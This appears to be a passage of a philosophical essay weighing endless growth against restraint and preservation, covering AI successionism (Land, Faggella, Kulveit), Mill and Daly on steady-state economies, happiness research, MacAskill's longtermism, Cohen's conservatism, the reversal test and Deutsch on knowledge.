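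Even if Land is right that unrestricted competition would end with minds that care only about improving themselves, this is a prediction about who would win, and it doesn't show that the outcome would be good. Smallpox spread and killed people for thousands of years, and nobody thinks it was wrong to eradicate it in the 1960s and 1970s. A person who learned that self-improving minds were going to win might have reason to try to stop the competition, and the argument from selection gives her no reason not to.

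### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, an American who runs an AI market research firm, states his value openly, without appealing to nature's ends. He defines a *worthy successor* as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants to see an expansion of *potentia*, a term he takes from Spinoza for all the powers a living thing uses to keep itself going. These include shells, eyesight, language and science. He thinks far more powers are still to come than humans could ever have, just as a sea snail could never have language. He wants a successor to be conscious and to keep developing new powers, and he opposes an uncontrolled race between AI companies because it might produce an unworthy one.

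Faggella claims that potentia is good and doesn't derive this from a forecast, so readers can test it like any other claim about final value. Two conscious successors could have exactly the same powers, while only one uses them to torment every weaker being it finds. If potentia and consciousness were all that mattered, the two would be equally worthy. Faggella could point to the words "morally valuable" in his definition, but then much of the worth comes from something other than power, and he would need to explain what that is. The serial killer example raised the same problem for Katsafanas's theory.

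Even if a future run by such beings would be better than one run by people, it doesn't follow that anyone may bring it about without people's consent. A family that would make better use of a house than its owner has no right to move in. Faggella's phrase "gladly prefer" suggests consent, but a few engineers could gladly prefer a successor while billions of other people did not.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, offered an explanation of why such views attract people. People find it painful to think that their work might help end humanity, especially if they build AI. An ideology in which replacement by machines is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain, so it can be expected to spread whether or not it is true. One speaker in the 2023 conversation described a milder form of this relief, saying that a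 new understanding had pulled him out of a nihilism in which the eventual heat death of the universe made everything pointless.

If Kulveit's explanation is right, people would come to admire a successor under this pressure whether or not it deserved it, so the fact that many clever engineers admire one is little reason to think it admirable. The explanation doesn't refute the ideology, and a successionist could explain the opposing view just as easily, as a species' attachment to itself.

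### Where the movements stand

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, although the wider transhumanist movement kept many of its ideas. Effective accelerationism never had an organisation, and its main route into politics has been Andreessen, who named Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Land among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* calls Andreessen an official adviser to the White House. It describes Land as an almost mythic figure in Silicon Valley, with a legend that partly concerns demons. A publisher on the American right brought out a collection of Land's blog posts in 2024.

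An adviser's reading list is weak evidence of what a government believes. Andreessen's argument does not depend on England's physics or Land's account of evolution. A voter who accepted the whole argument could still ask, as growth continued, whether the techno-capital machine was working for her.

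## An economy that stops growing: Mill, Daly and their successors

Beff Jezos and bayeslord warned that a civilization held in a static equilibrium would probably end in catastrophe. The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill (1806–73), by contrast, expected economic growth to end and looked forward to it. His *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) devotes a chapter to this *stationary state*, in which population and capital no longer increase. He begins the chapter by asking where industrial progress is leading, and in what condition it will leave people when it stops.

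### Why Mill welcomed what other economists dreaded

Earlier economists also thought growth would end. David Ricardo argued that a growing population has to farm worse and worse land, so food becomes more expensive, wages have to rise to cover it, and profits fall until nobody has a reason to invest. Adam Smith believed that workers live well only while demand for labour grows faster than the workforce. When demand stops growing, they compete for the same jobs until their wages barely support them.

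Mill accepted much of this but pointed out that growth doesn't protect workers if their numbers rise as fast as capital. If output and population both grow by 2 per cent a year, there will be 2.7 times as many workers after fifty years, but the average worker will be no richer. Workers therefore need smaller families even in a growing economy, and a population that has learned to limit its size has much less to fear when growth ends.

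Mill also disliked the life that growth encouraged, in which everyone struggled to get ahead. He thought people would live best where nobody was poor, nobody wanted to be richer, and nobody feared being pushed back by others. In his view, only poor countries still needed to produce much more, while rich ones needed to distribute wealth better, partly by limiting how much anyone could inherit.

Mill expected a stationary economy to leave as much room as ever for intellectual, moral and social progress, and thought people would be more likely to achieve it once they were less absorbed in making money. Technology would keep improving too, but people would use it to work less. Suppose a new loom doubles the cloth a weaver can make in an hour. In a growing economy she may still work ten hours and make twice as much cloth, while in a stationary one she can make the same amount as before and go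 home after five. Mill doubted that any invention up to his time had shortened anyone's working day.

Mill preferred an economy of constant scale but still prized knowledge. The two are compatible because a society can change what it owns without owning more, for example by scrapping an old observatory and using the steel for a better one. He valued constant scale mainly as a means of helping people to live and think well. He also wanted to keep some land wild, as a place for solitude. Howarth (2012), in *Sustainability, Well-Being, and Economic Growth*, quotes his hope that people would be "content to be stationary, long before necessity compels them to it".

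Mill added a condition, which his admirers seldom mention, that a country must not fall far behind its neighbours in production, because it may have to defend itself. Cowen's worry about a richer tyrant is much the same, and it means that a country could not safely stop growing while its rivals carried on.

### Daly's constant stocks

The American economist Herman Daly (1938–2022), who worked for several years at the World Bank, turned Mill's idea into a programme. His *steady state* is an economy that keeps its population and its stock of physical goods constant with the smallest workable flow of matter and energy. This flow, which Daly calls *throughput*, starts as resources from mines, wells and fields and ends as waste.

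If a stock of size *S* lasts *L* years on average, people have to replace *S*/*L* of it each year. A town that keeps 1,000 refrigerators needs 100 new ones a year if each lasts ten years, but only 50 if each lasts twenty. The same holds for people. A constant population with a life expectancy of 80 years has 12.5 births and 12.5 deaths a year for every thousand people. Daly splits the benefit people get from each unit of throughput into two parts:

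service/throughput = (service/stock) × (stock/throughput).

Better refrigerators raise the first ratio and longer-lasting ones raise the second, so people can become better off while the stock stays constant and the throughput falls. The economist Kenneth Boulding, quoted in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth* (Naudé, 2026), made the related point that people would consume less and be better off if clothes never wore out and houses never decayed.

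Daly (2019) argues in *Growthism* that even a steady-state economy can't last forever. It still draws on finite sources of low-entropy matter and energy, so its technology has to keep changing as those sources run down. Recycling helps less than its advocates hope, because it takes energy, which can't be recycled, and supplies only about a third of the gold, silver and copper that people use. He calls the steady state a "journey of no return", though a slower one than growth.

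Daly also thinks rich countries have passed the point where growth is worth having. He calls growth *uneconomic* when the extra goods are worth less than the natural services people lose by producing them. GDP cannot show this because it leaves out the depletion of natural resources and counts spending on repairing the damage as a gain. In 1989, Daly and the theologian John Cobb proposed an index that subtracts such costs, and other researchers developed it into the Genuine Progress Indicator. In 2013, Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues estimated from figures for 17 countries that the indicator had peaked per person in 1978, although GDP per person kept rising. Their result depends heavily on the prices they gave to things nobody sells, such as a stable climate, so it supports Daly only as far as one accepts those prices.

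His case against endless physical growth is much stronger. Naudé cites a calculation that if energy use keeps rising by 2.3 per cent a year, or about tenfold each century, waste heat alone would boil the surface of the Earth in some 400 years, however clean the energy was. But GDP measures the value of goods, not their weight. If doctors learn to cure a disease with the same equipment and staff, they produce more value from the same throughput. GDP might therefore grow somewhat for a long time in the kind of steady state Mill hoped for. Daly would agree that improvement can continue, but he thinks people greatly overestimate how far they can separate the value of production from the resources it uses.

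### How to hold an economy steady

In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), Daly proposed institutions to keep each quantity within bounds. The government would auction a limited number of rights to extract each basic resource. It would set a minimum and a maximum income, and a maximum for personal wealth. It would also give people licences to have children, enough for about two per couple, and people could sell their licences or give them away. Daly took the idea of these licences from Boulding.

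He preferred quotas to efficiency standards because people who save fuel often spend the savings on using more of it. If engines become 25 per cent more efficient but people drive 40 per cent further, they burn 12 per cent more fuel (1.4/1.25 = 1.12). A fixed quota limits the total fuel burned, however far people want to drive.

In *We Must Always Pursue Economic Growth*, the American philosopher Brian Kogelmann (2022) objects to the means of stopping growth, without claiming that more wealth is always better. He argues that growth tends to happen by itself under certain conditions, that people have moral reasons to want those conditions anyway, and that a government could stop growth only by undermining them. If, for instance, growth comes from people's freedom to start businesses and try out inventions, a government would have to restrict that freedom. Carroll (2024), in *Must We Always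 Pursue Economic Growth*, points out that this argument applies to countries already growing. For the others, Kogelmann would have to argue that they have a duty to create the right conditions.

The objection counts heavily against birth licences, since a state that enforced them would have to punish people for having children. The licences are also out of date in many places. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women in more than half of all countries were having fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population constant. The objection counts less against auctioning the right to mine copper, which restricts people much as a fishing quota does. It would not apply if people stopped an economy from growing by choosing shorter working weeks.

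### Whether more income still makes people better off

Mill and Daly's case would be much easier to make if people in rich countries no longer gained from higher incomes. The American economist Richard Easterlin gave the first large body of evidence for this in "Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?" (1974). He compared surveys from 19 countries and found that within each country richer people were happier on average. But Americans were not consistently happier in 1970 than in 1946, although they had become much richer. To explain this contrast, called the *Easterlin paradox*, he suggested that people judge their incomes against those of others, so few feel better off when everybody's income rises together.

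Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008 with surveys from many more countries, including a Gallup poll that covered 131. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, and that the relationship was about as strong between countries as within them. A one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income was associated with a rise of roughly 0.35 standard deviations in life satisfaction. At that rate, doubling everyone's income would raise satisfaction by about 0.24 standard deviations, whether they started with $1,000 a year or $50,000. In 2013 they looked for an income above which the relationship disappeared and found none.

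In 2010, Easterlin and his colleagues replied that long-run trends matter more than comparisons between countries at one time. They followed 37 countries for between 12 and 34 years and found that happiness had not risen faster where income had grown faster. Stevenson and Wolfers agreed that Americans had not become happier since the 1970s, but attributed the similar result for Japan to changes in the survey questions.

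The dispute has lasted partly because the predicted effect is small. If income grows by 2 per cent a year, a slope of 0.35 implies that satisfaction rises by only 0.07 standard deviations in a decade. A recession, a change in family life or a new way of asking the question could easily hide a rise that small. Over a century the gain would be large, at about 0.7 standard deviations, but hardly any survey has run that long.

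Studies of individuals mostly find that income still affects the happiness of people who are already comfortable. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' daily feelings stopped improving above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth then used phones to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and found no such limit. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed his data in 2023. They found that feelings levelled off above about $100,000 only for the unhappiest fifth or so, and kept improving with income for everyone else.

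These people may differ in ways other than income, but lotteries give money to people at random. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and found that winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less. But a winner becomes richer than her neighbours, whereas growth makes her neighbours richer too, so the lottery cannot separate the pleasure of having more from the pleasure of having more than others. Easterlin's explanation depends on that distinction.

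Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) found some support for Mill in places with very little money. They surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities around the world, most of which had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, similar to that in many rich countries. This shows that people can be satisfied without much money, but it doesn't show that people used to a rich economy would be satisfied if that economy stopped growing.

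Surveys of satisfaction also omit people who have died, so their averages leave out much of what medicine has achieved. Suppose average satisfaction is 7 out of 10 in two societies, but people live for 60 years in one and 80 in the other. Multiplying satisfaction by length of life gives 420 for the first and 560 for the second.

### Stagnation and the long-term future

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill thinks growth has improved life, but he fears its end mainly because progress could stall at a dangerous stage of technology. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he defends longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is, so her only safe course is to reach the top. Similarly, people might stop making progress after learning to design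 deadly viruses but before learning to defend themselves against them.

MacAskill expects progress to slow because each discovery makes the next one harder and because populations are likely to shrink. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A smaller population would have fewer researchers when more are needed. MacAskill suggests that the whole world could become like Switzerland, with good universities but too few people to advance quickly. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that much of the world could first be educated to the Swiss level. But if that quadrupled the number of researchers and the population then halved every fifty years, the gain would disappear in a century.

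Schliesser is more convincing when he questions how certain the forecast is. MacAskill relies on the economist Chad Jones, who wrote that his own results were not a forecast and that artificial intelligence might keep new ideas coming even with fewer people. Schliesser also doubts MacAskill's claim that the number of atoms limits growth, because people might keep getting more value from each atom, but MacAskill has the stronger case on this point. Growth of 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years would multiply output by about 10^86. The Milky Way's stars and gas contain something like 10^68 atoms, so each atom would have to yield a billion billion times the output of today's world economy.

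*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects to the word "stagnation" because a steady state is an equilibrium in which many things keep changing. It also accuses MacAskill of wanting endless growth, overlooking his belief that growth must eventually stop. The objection to "stagnation" is fair in Mill's case, since he expected invention to continue in the stationary state. But invention might slow greatly. Suppose a society puts one unit of effort into research each year, the first advance takes one unit, and each later advance takes 10 per cent more than the one before. It will make about 25 advances in the first century and only about 23 in the next nine centuries. Raising research spending every year is hard if output is constant. A society that began by spending 3 per cent of its output on research and raised the amount by 3 per cent a year would be spending all its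 output on research after about 119 years. The Niskanen Center raises the same difficulty for public and private research budgets when tax revenues are flat.

Whether it is safer to stop developing technology depends on how risky further development would be. Suppose today's technology has a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilization each century. Suppose also that people could develop good defences in one century, at a 5 per cent risk, after which the danger would fall to 0.1 per cent a century. Over a thousand years, a civilization that stopped would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving, against 94 per cent for one that continued. But if the century of development carried a 25 per cent risk, stopping would give the better chance of survival for about the first fifteen centuries, and people could use some of that time to prepare. MacAskill's argument therefore requires an estimate of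 future dangers as well as present ones.

Other philosophers who care about the distant future reach the opposite conclusion. They reason that past benefits do not guarantee future ones, because the largest gains may come from inventions that people can make only once. Clean water and vaccines, for example, saved enormous numbers of children, but that gain cannot be repeated. If further technology adds little to well-being but continues to add risks, people who want the future to go well should be able to slow it down, stop it or even reverse some of it. This argument requires only that such a time might come, and that a society which has never learned to stop would be unable to do so when it needed to.

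The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *The Sceptical Optimist* (2015) that new technology improves well-being less than it might seem to, because people adjust their expectations to the technology they grow up with. A child who has always had a fast computer gets no special joy from it. In *How to Think about Progress* (2024), Agar, Whatley and Weijers likewise urge readers to expect smaller gains in well-being from breakthroughs, even if the breakthroughs happen. But people don't get used to an untreated toothache as they do to a slow computer, and adaptation can't make up for dying at the age of three. The argument is therefore more convincing for consumer goods than for medicine, which still has no cure for dementia or many cancers.

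Governments have withdrawn a few technologies. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and by 2021 every country had stopped selling leaded petrol for cars. Both had substitutes that worked nearly as well. It would be much harder to withdraw something that people wanted and could not replace, and a country that gave up a militarily useful technology alone would fail Mill's condition that it keep up with its neighbours. The power to stop dangerous inventions could also be used to stop the defences MacAskill hopes for. Even so, he has some reason to want this power, since the civilisation he compares to a climber would be safer if it could pause at a safe point when the next technology looked dangerous.

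### Poor countries and politics without growth

World output per person is a little over a quarter of that in the United States, after allowing for differences in prices. If world output stopped rising today and everybody received an equal share, Americans would lose almost three-quarters of their income. If Americans kept what they have, billions of people would stay poor. Mill avoided this problem by asking only rich countries to stop growing, and Daly also thought rich countries should make room for growth elsewhere. But poor countries sell much of what they make to rich ones, so they might grow more slowly if rich countries stopped buying more.

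Daly suspects that politicians love growth because it is a substitute for sharing. Many people would miss growth for the same reason. If an economy grows from 100 units to 120, the poorest group can gain 20 units without anyone else losing, but if it stays at 100, anything they gain has to come from other people, who may vote against it. Shkliarevsky (2022) adds in *Infinite Growth* that opponents of growth have no clear plan for workers whose industries would disappear.

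The American economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people are more tolerant and generous when their living standards are rising. He drew on the histories of several democracies and admitted that the United States of the 1930s was an exception, since the Depression led to the more generous policies of the New Deal. His cases also concern societies in which people expected growth and didn't get it. Mill had in mind a people who no longer wanted to be richer, and nobody has yet observed a modern democracy like that.

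Some economists doubt that a capitalist economy can stay the same size. Naudé describes the Swiss economist Hans Christoph Binswanger's argument that the economy must either grow or shrink, because firms borrow to invest and have to earn enough to pay interest. Tim Jackson and Peter Victor tested this in 2015 with a computer model of an economy with banks and interest-bearing debt, and found that the modelled economy could remain stationary. If a firm pays 5 units of interest and the lender spends all 5 on the firm's goods, the firm can pay again next year without selling more. If the lender saves the interest and lends it out again, debts keep growing, so a stationary economy would need its owners of capital to spend roughly what they earn.

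## Keeping what is already valuable: Cohen's conservatism and the reversal test

Mill's stationary society could scrap an old observatory and use its steel for a better one. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people could have a reason to keep the old observatory. Although he was a lifelong socialist, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things in *Rescuing conservatism*, even when people could replace them with more valuable ones.

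### Valuing a thing and valuing what it carries

If a painting mattered only because it is beautiful, nobody would have a reason to stop someone from scraping it off and painting a slightly more beautiful picture on the same canvas. Cohen thought that anyone who reasons this way values the beauty but not the painting, which they treat as a replaceable container for it. He used the term *particular value* for the value a painting has as the particular thing it is. Someone who values it in this way has a reason to keep it.

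Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo carved his David from a unique material and later realised that he could have used it for a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be even better. He can still break up the David to carve the Eve, but on Cohen's view he should leave the David alone.

A thing has *personal value* because of its relation to a particular person. A woman may keep her wedding dress while agreeing that shops sell finer ones. Her reason to keep it is her own, whereas the particular value of the David gives even people who have never seen it a reason to preserve it.

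Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given and not try to control everything. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson describes an appreciative stance towards the given world and uses Cohen as an example of someone who held this stance without being politically conservative.

### How strong the reason is

Cohen accepted that a much better replacement may justify giving up something valuable, though people should still regret the loss. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an early version of Cohen's paper in which he asks readers not to expect him to say how far the truth in conservatism should yield to other truths.

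Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the view as a formula. If an existing thing has intrinsic value *x*, a replacement would have *y*, and the existing thing has extra particular value Δ(*x*), people should replace it only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose a cathedral is worth 100 and its particular value adds another 10. People should keep it if the alternative is worth 108, but replace it if the alternative is worth 116. Bader points out that if they wrongly build the cathedral worth 108, its own particular value then protects it, and they should no longer replace it with the one worth 116. A society that only considered improvements of 8 would therefore never make one, though it would accept two of them at once. It is odd for a conservative principle to favour large changes over gradual reform. Cohen could reply that gradual repairs improve a cathedral without replacing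 it, but successive models of a machine are separate things.

Bader also asks why the replacement should not gain particular value as soon as it exists. If it does, the comparison is between 110 and 118, and the bias towards the old cathedral disappears. He thinks it would be better to say that existing things have a status people should respect, rather than extra value. This avoids the double counting but provides no formula for deciding when a replacement is good enough.

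Cohen would also have to explain why his bias applies only to good things. If existing good things deserve extra protection, existing bad things might deserve extra hostility. Suppose an institution is worth −10 and people have an extra reason worth 5 to get rid of it. They should then accept a replacement worth −13, and by the same reasoning exchange that for one worth −16. Each exchange would seem to be an improvement, although the institutions kept getting worse.

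It is also doubtful that existence itself matters much. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo can carve the Eve without destroying the David, but as soon as he finishes her he thinks of a better statue that would require destroying her. Far fewer people would object to this, although she is as real as the David. Pugh and colleagues conclude that the David's history explains much of the objection to destroying it. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism (2021)* argues that people who judge actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by valuing historical significance as an end in itself. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to the pain of losing things people are attached to. On that account, the reason to keep a thing would weaken as people stopped caring about it.

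### A language and its successor

Imagine an island where 30,000 people speak a language found nowhere else. Linguists have designed a new language that children learn in half the time. It has fewer ambiguities and a word for every scientific concept. The islanders are deciding whether to raise their children to speak only the new language.

If a language matters only for what people can do with it, the islanders should switch. On Cohen's view, they have two reasons to hesitate. The old language is valuable in its own right, with puns, poems and ways of addressing relatives that nobody can translate exactly, so even foreigners have some reason to want it to survive. The islanders' grandparents also told them stories in it, which gives the islanders a reason that foreigners don't share. Saving children a year of lessons would probably not outweigh both reasons. But if speaking only the old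 language shut the islanders out of hospitals and most jobs, the switch might be justified, and they would still be right to mourn what they gave up.

The parents could also teach their children both languages, just as Michelangelo could make both statues if he had enough marble. That takes more of the children's time, and it may fail because children tend to use whichever language their friends use. Recordings and dictionaries would preserve evidence of the old language but not the practice of speaking it. Unlike a statue, a language survives only if people spend part of their lives using it, and parents who choose to preserve it are choosing for their children too.

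Languages also survive by changing. Few English speakers can read *Beowulf* without special study, although no generation decided to replace English. Cohen's principle doesn't settle which changes preserve a practice and which destroy it. For technologies that change people gradually, that question may matter more than the size of the bias.

### The reversal test

Preferring what already exists can also be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In one experiment they describe, students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap it for the other. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although around half should have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have become fond of their gifts.

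A survey of Californian electricity customers is harder to explain that way, because few people value power cuts. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their current price and reliability, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group already had. In the second group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their own service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

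Bostrom and Ord suspected that this bias lay behind opposition to technologies that would safely raise human intelligence. Their test for it works as follows:

1. Take someone who thinks that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If the answer is yes, this person thinks the present level is a *local optimum*, better than the levels just above and below it.
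4. Ask why that should be so. If there is no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that most levels of most quantities are not local optima. If three of a quantity's hundred possible values were local optima, a value picked at random would have a 3 per cent chance of being one. But nobody picked the present level at random, so someone who defends it may be able to explain why it is good.

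Evolution could supply such an explanation. The average size of the human heart relative to the body is probably close to the best, because people with much larger or smaller hearts would have left fewer descendants. Bostrom and Ord accept this but deny that the same argument applies to intelligence. A larger brain once needed extra food that was scarce and made childbirth more dangerous, and both problems are now less serious. Evolution also favours traits that help people have descendants, and those traits may not make their lives better.

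Transition costs can justify keeping something even if an alternative would be better. The metric system may be better than American units, but the United States might lose more by switching than it would gain. Likewise, making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit and would require new clothes, doors and cars. Bostrom and Ord think raising intelligence is different because schools would have to adjust only once but the benefits would last.

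Risk is a good reason to avoid a change if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that greater intelligence could bring benefits nobody can yet imagine, and could help people deal with pandemics and other dangers. This is a fair reply when people can recover from a mistake. But even a small chance that a change would kill everyone could outweigh a great deal of unexpected good.

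Some philosophers think people should benefit only those who already exist or will exist regardless of what anyone decides, so they may see no reason to create cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord answer that existing people could benefit from having cleverer children to care for them in old age, and that hardly anyone would swallow lead paint to become less intelligent.

The test doesn't always favour new technology. The American philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it would give parents more influence over what their children are like. Bostrom and Ord think he may pass the test, since he seems to believe parents already have too much. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less but did not want shorter ones either, so under the test it needed to explain why the present span was about right.

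### The contaminated water supply

Someone might still claim that the drawbacks and risks of raising intelligence are too great, and nobody can measure all of them. The *double reversal test* doesn't require measuring them. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison gets into the water supply and people cannot remove it. It will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. It seems clear that people should take the therapy.

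Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster, because the poison will no longer offset the therapy. To stay as they are, they would have to add more poison to the water or have brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord think either would be absurd. But that implies it is good for people to end up more intelligent, so they ask why it would not also have been good to use the therapy if the poison had never appeared.

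This test is more demanding than the original because someone who refuses to restore the poison has already taken adaptation, risk and the difficulty of adjusting into account. Most people would probably still refuse if they could return to their old level by taking a single harmless pill, which suggests that they object to more than the poisoning.

Cohen's followers cannot easily avoid this objection by distinguishing between changing people and letting them change, because Cohen thought that people should sometimes actively preserve valuable things. If the present level of intelligence were one of those things, his followers would have some reason to take the pill. A better reply is that people can become slightly cleverer without losing anything they cherish. Bostrom and Ord say that their test is less conclusive about very large changes. A hundred small rises in intelligence might each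 be harmless but together produce beings who no longer cared about anything their ancestors had loved.

### Nebel's partial defence

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) accepts that Cohen's conservatism involves status quo bias but argues that the bias can be rational. He uses "bias" to mean a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, without assuming that it is a mistake.

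He first considers the view that people's reasons depend only on what they want. He argues that this view makes it hard to condemn status quo bias, because people may keep the bias even when they know all the facts. Favouring whatever exists now is no more arbitrary than favouring whatever is good for oneself, which hardly anyone calls irrational.

If some reasons don't depend on what people want, Cohen's principle can explain why status quo bias is sometimes correct. Suppose either raising or lowering human intelligence would damage an existing way of life that is worth keeping. Someone who opposes both changes then has an answer to the reversal test. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve that way of life may be too weak to outweigh the benefits of greater intelligence.

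Cohen thought the reversal test didn't apply to his view, because the test is about the value of consequences, while his view is about how people should treat valuable things. Nebel replies that an outcome can be better partly because people in it act as they should, so a world in which people rightly preserve a valuable thing is better in one respect than a world in which they don't.

Nebel also describes a genie who offers to move British traffic from the left side of the road to the right at no cost. Every sign would change overnight, and every driver would remember having always driven on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because drivers use it now. The case suggests that anyone who invokes Cohen's principle to defend the status quo should be able to name a valuable thing that would disappear. The islanders can name their language.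 The average score on an intelligence test doesn't qualify because nobody cherishes it, and "our way of life" is vague enough to justify opposing almost anything.

Nebel warns that people can use the principle as an excuse and apply it too often. The principle gives no reason to preserve an injustice, though good and bad things may occur together. His example, borrowed from Cohen, is ancient Egypt, which had both pyramids and slavery. Nebel thinks ending an injustice usually matters more than keeping the valuable things bound up with it, but that people may still regret losing them.

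### Whether to keep the human condition as it is

Cohen thought his principle applied to human beings. He imagined a man who gradually replaces defective pieces of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called it "a ghastly scenario". He also said he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, even envy, partly because they are part of what makes people the particular creatures we cherish.

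The example of envy is hard to accept, because a person can love a friend, faults included, and still be glad when the friend stops being jealous. Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's principle does not support a general objection to enhancement and may sometimes support enhancement, because people can use technology to preserve what is valuable in them. Keeping existing people alive, for example, is more conservative than letting a new generation replace them. *An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement (2016)* argues that people may need biomedical enhancements to protect their present values from the effects of other technologies. If machines made most decisions faster than people could follow, people who valued governing themselves might need better memories to keep doing so.

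Cohen's principle therefore supports preserving continuity more than preventing change. It gives a stronger reason against replacing all humans at once with better creatures than against letting people improve their own hearing.

### The test in the other direction

Most supporters of endless growth would pass the reversal test. Cowen wants faster growth and Andreessen wants ever more energy, and neither claims that the present rate or level is the best. Daly would pass too, because he thinks rich countries have already grown past the best size.

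But Bostrom and Ord mention that supporters of enhancement might have a bias towards the new, which the reversal test cannot detect because it applies only to people who reject changes in both directions. A converse test could. We could ask someone who wants more of a quantity whether a further increase would still be good once people had that much, and repeat the question at each new level. Someone who always answers yes believes that more never makes things worse. The rarity of local optima doesn't support this belief, since even a curve with only one peak falls after it. Supporters of endless growth should therefore have to explain why there is no peak, just as defenders of the present have to explain why it is a local optimum.

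Someone who values knowledge could accept this burden and say that learning another truth never makes the truths already known less valuable. It is harder to make a similar claim about energy use, because it produces waste heat, and harder still to show that a growing economy will never destroy more of value than it creates.

The double reversal test also works less well for growth than for intelligence. Suppose a crop disease lowers a country's growth from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, and people restore it to 2 per cent by working five more hours a week. When the disease disappears, they could keep working the extra hours and have 3 per cent growth. Going back to shorter hours would not be absurd, and Mill would probably have advised it. Unlike the gene therapy, which takes no effort to keep, the faster growth would require the extra work every week.

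### How far the two views can go together

Growth and preservation don't conflict when people can add new things without destroying old ones, and growth can even make preservation easier. Suppose that people create new things worth keeping each year, and that looking after each year's creations costs 0.05 per cent of the first year's output every year after. If output never rises, upkeep will take all of it after two thousand years. If output grows by 1 per cent a year and people create the same amount each year, upkeep will never take more than about 2 per cent. Even if the amount they create grows as fast as output, upkeep will level off at about 5 per cent. A society that wanted to keep everything worth keeping would therefore have a reason to grow, or else to create less.

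Money cannot remove every conflict. A valley can hold a village or a reservoir but not both, and wealth cannot give children a second childhood in which to master another language. In such cases a society could, like Cowen, treat growth as something to pursue within limits, and include the protection of certain irreplaceable things among those limits. Someone who valued growth above everything else could not accept this, because protecting any valley might one day slow growth.

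The hardest conflict would be with a successor to humanity of the kind Faggella hopes for. Cohen's principle would give people a reason to keep humanity even if the successor were somewhat better. But if that reason has limited weight, a good enough successor would outweigh it, just as the cathedral worth 116 outweighed the old one. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* argues that Cohen's view cannot by itself support the objection to enhancement, and adds that people may reasonably be partial to humanity. But partiality may also be outweighed, so those who would refuse every successor, however good, need another argument, such as an appeal to consent.

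## Unlimited inquiry or restraint: Deutsch, Jonas and Bostrom

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any society that stops creating knowledge will eventually meet a problem it cannot solve. In his view, a civilization cannot be preserved by leaving it alone, as a painting or a valley often can. If he is right, inquiry is necessary for survival as well as good in itself, and even people who care nothing for science have a reason to want inquiry to continue.

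### Problems that never run out

Deutsch holds that problems are inevitable but soluble. Eliason quotes him as saying that people can bring about any physical change the laws of nature permit, "given the right knowledge". Problems are inevitable because nobody can know beforehand what people will discover or what problems the discoveries will cause. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast the world's energy supply. The forecast could not have included nuclear power, which depended on physics nobody yet knew, or the movement that later turned people against it.

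"Soluble" here means that a solution is possible, but people may not find it in time. Deutsch worries, for example, that if an asteroid came from an unexpected direction, deflecting it might require nuclear-powered spaceships that people might not have time to build. He therefore wants knowledge to grow before anyone can say what it is for. He trusts fundamental knowledge most, because it can help with dangers nobody has thought of.

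Suppose a society that learns nothing has a 5 per cent chance each century of meeting a fatal problem. It has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting two thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. A second society that starts with the same risk but halves it every century has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving forever. But if its discoveries create dangers as fast as they remove them, its risk stays at 5 per cent and it does no better than the first. Deutsch therefore has to show that the growth of knowledge lowers the total risk, not only that it solves problems.

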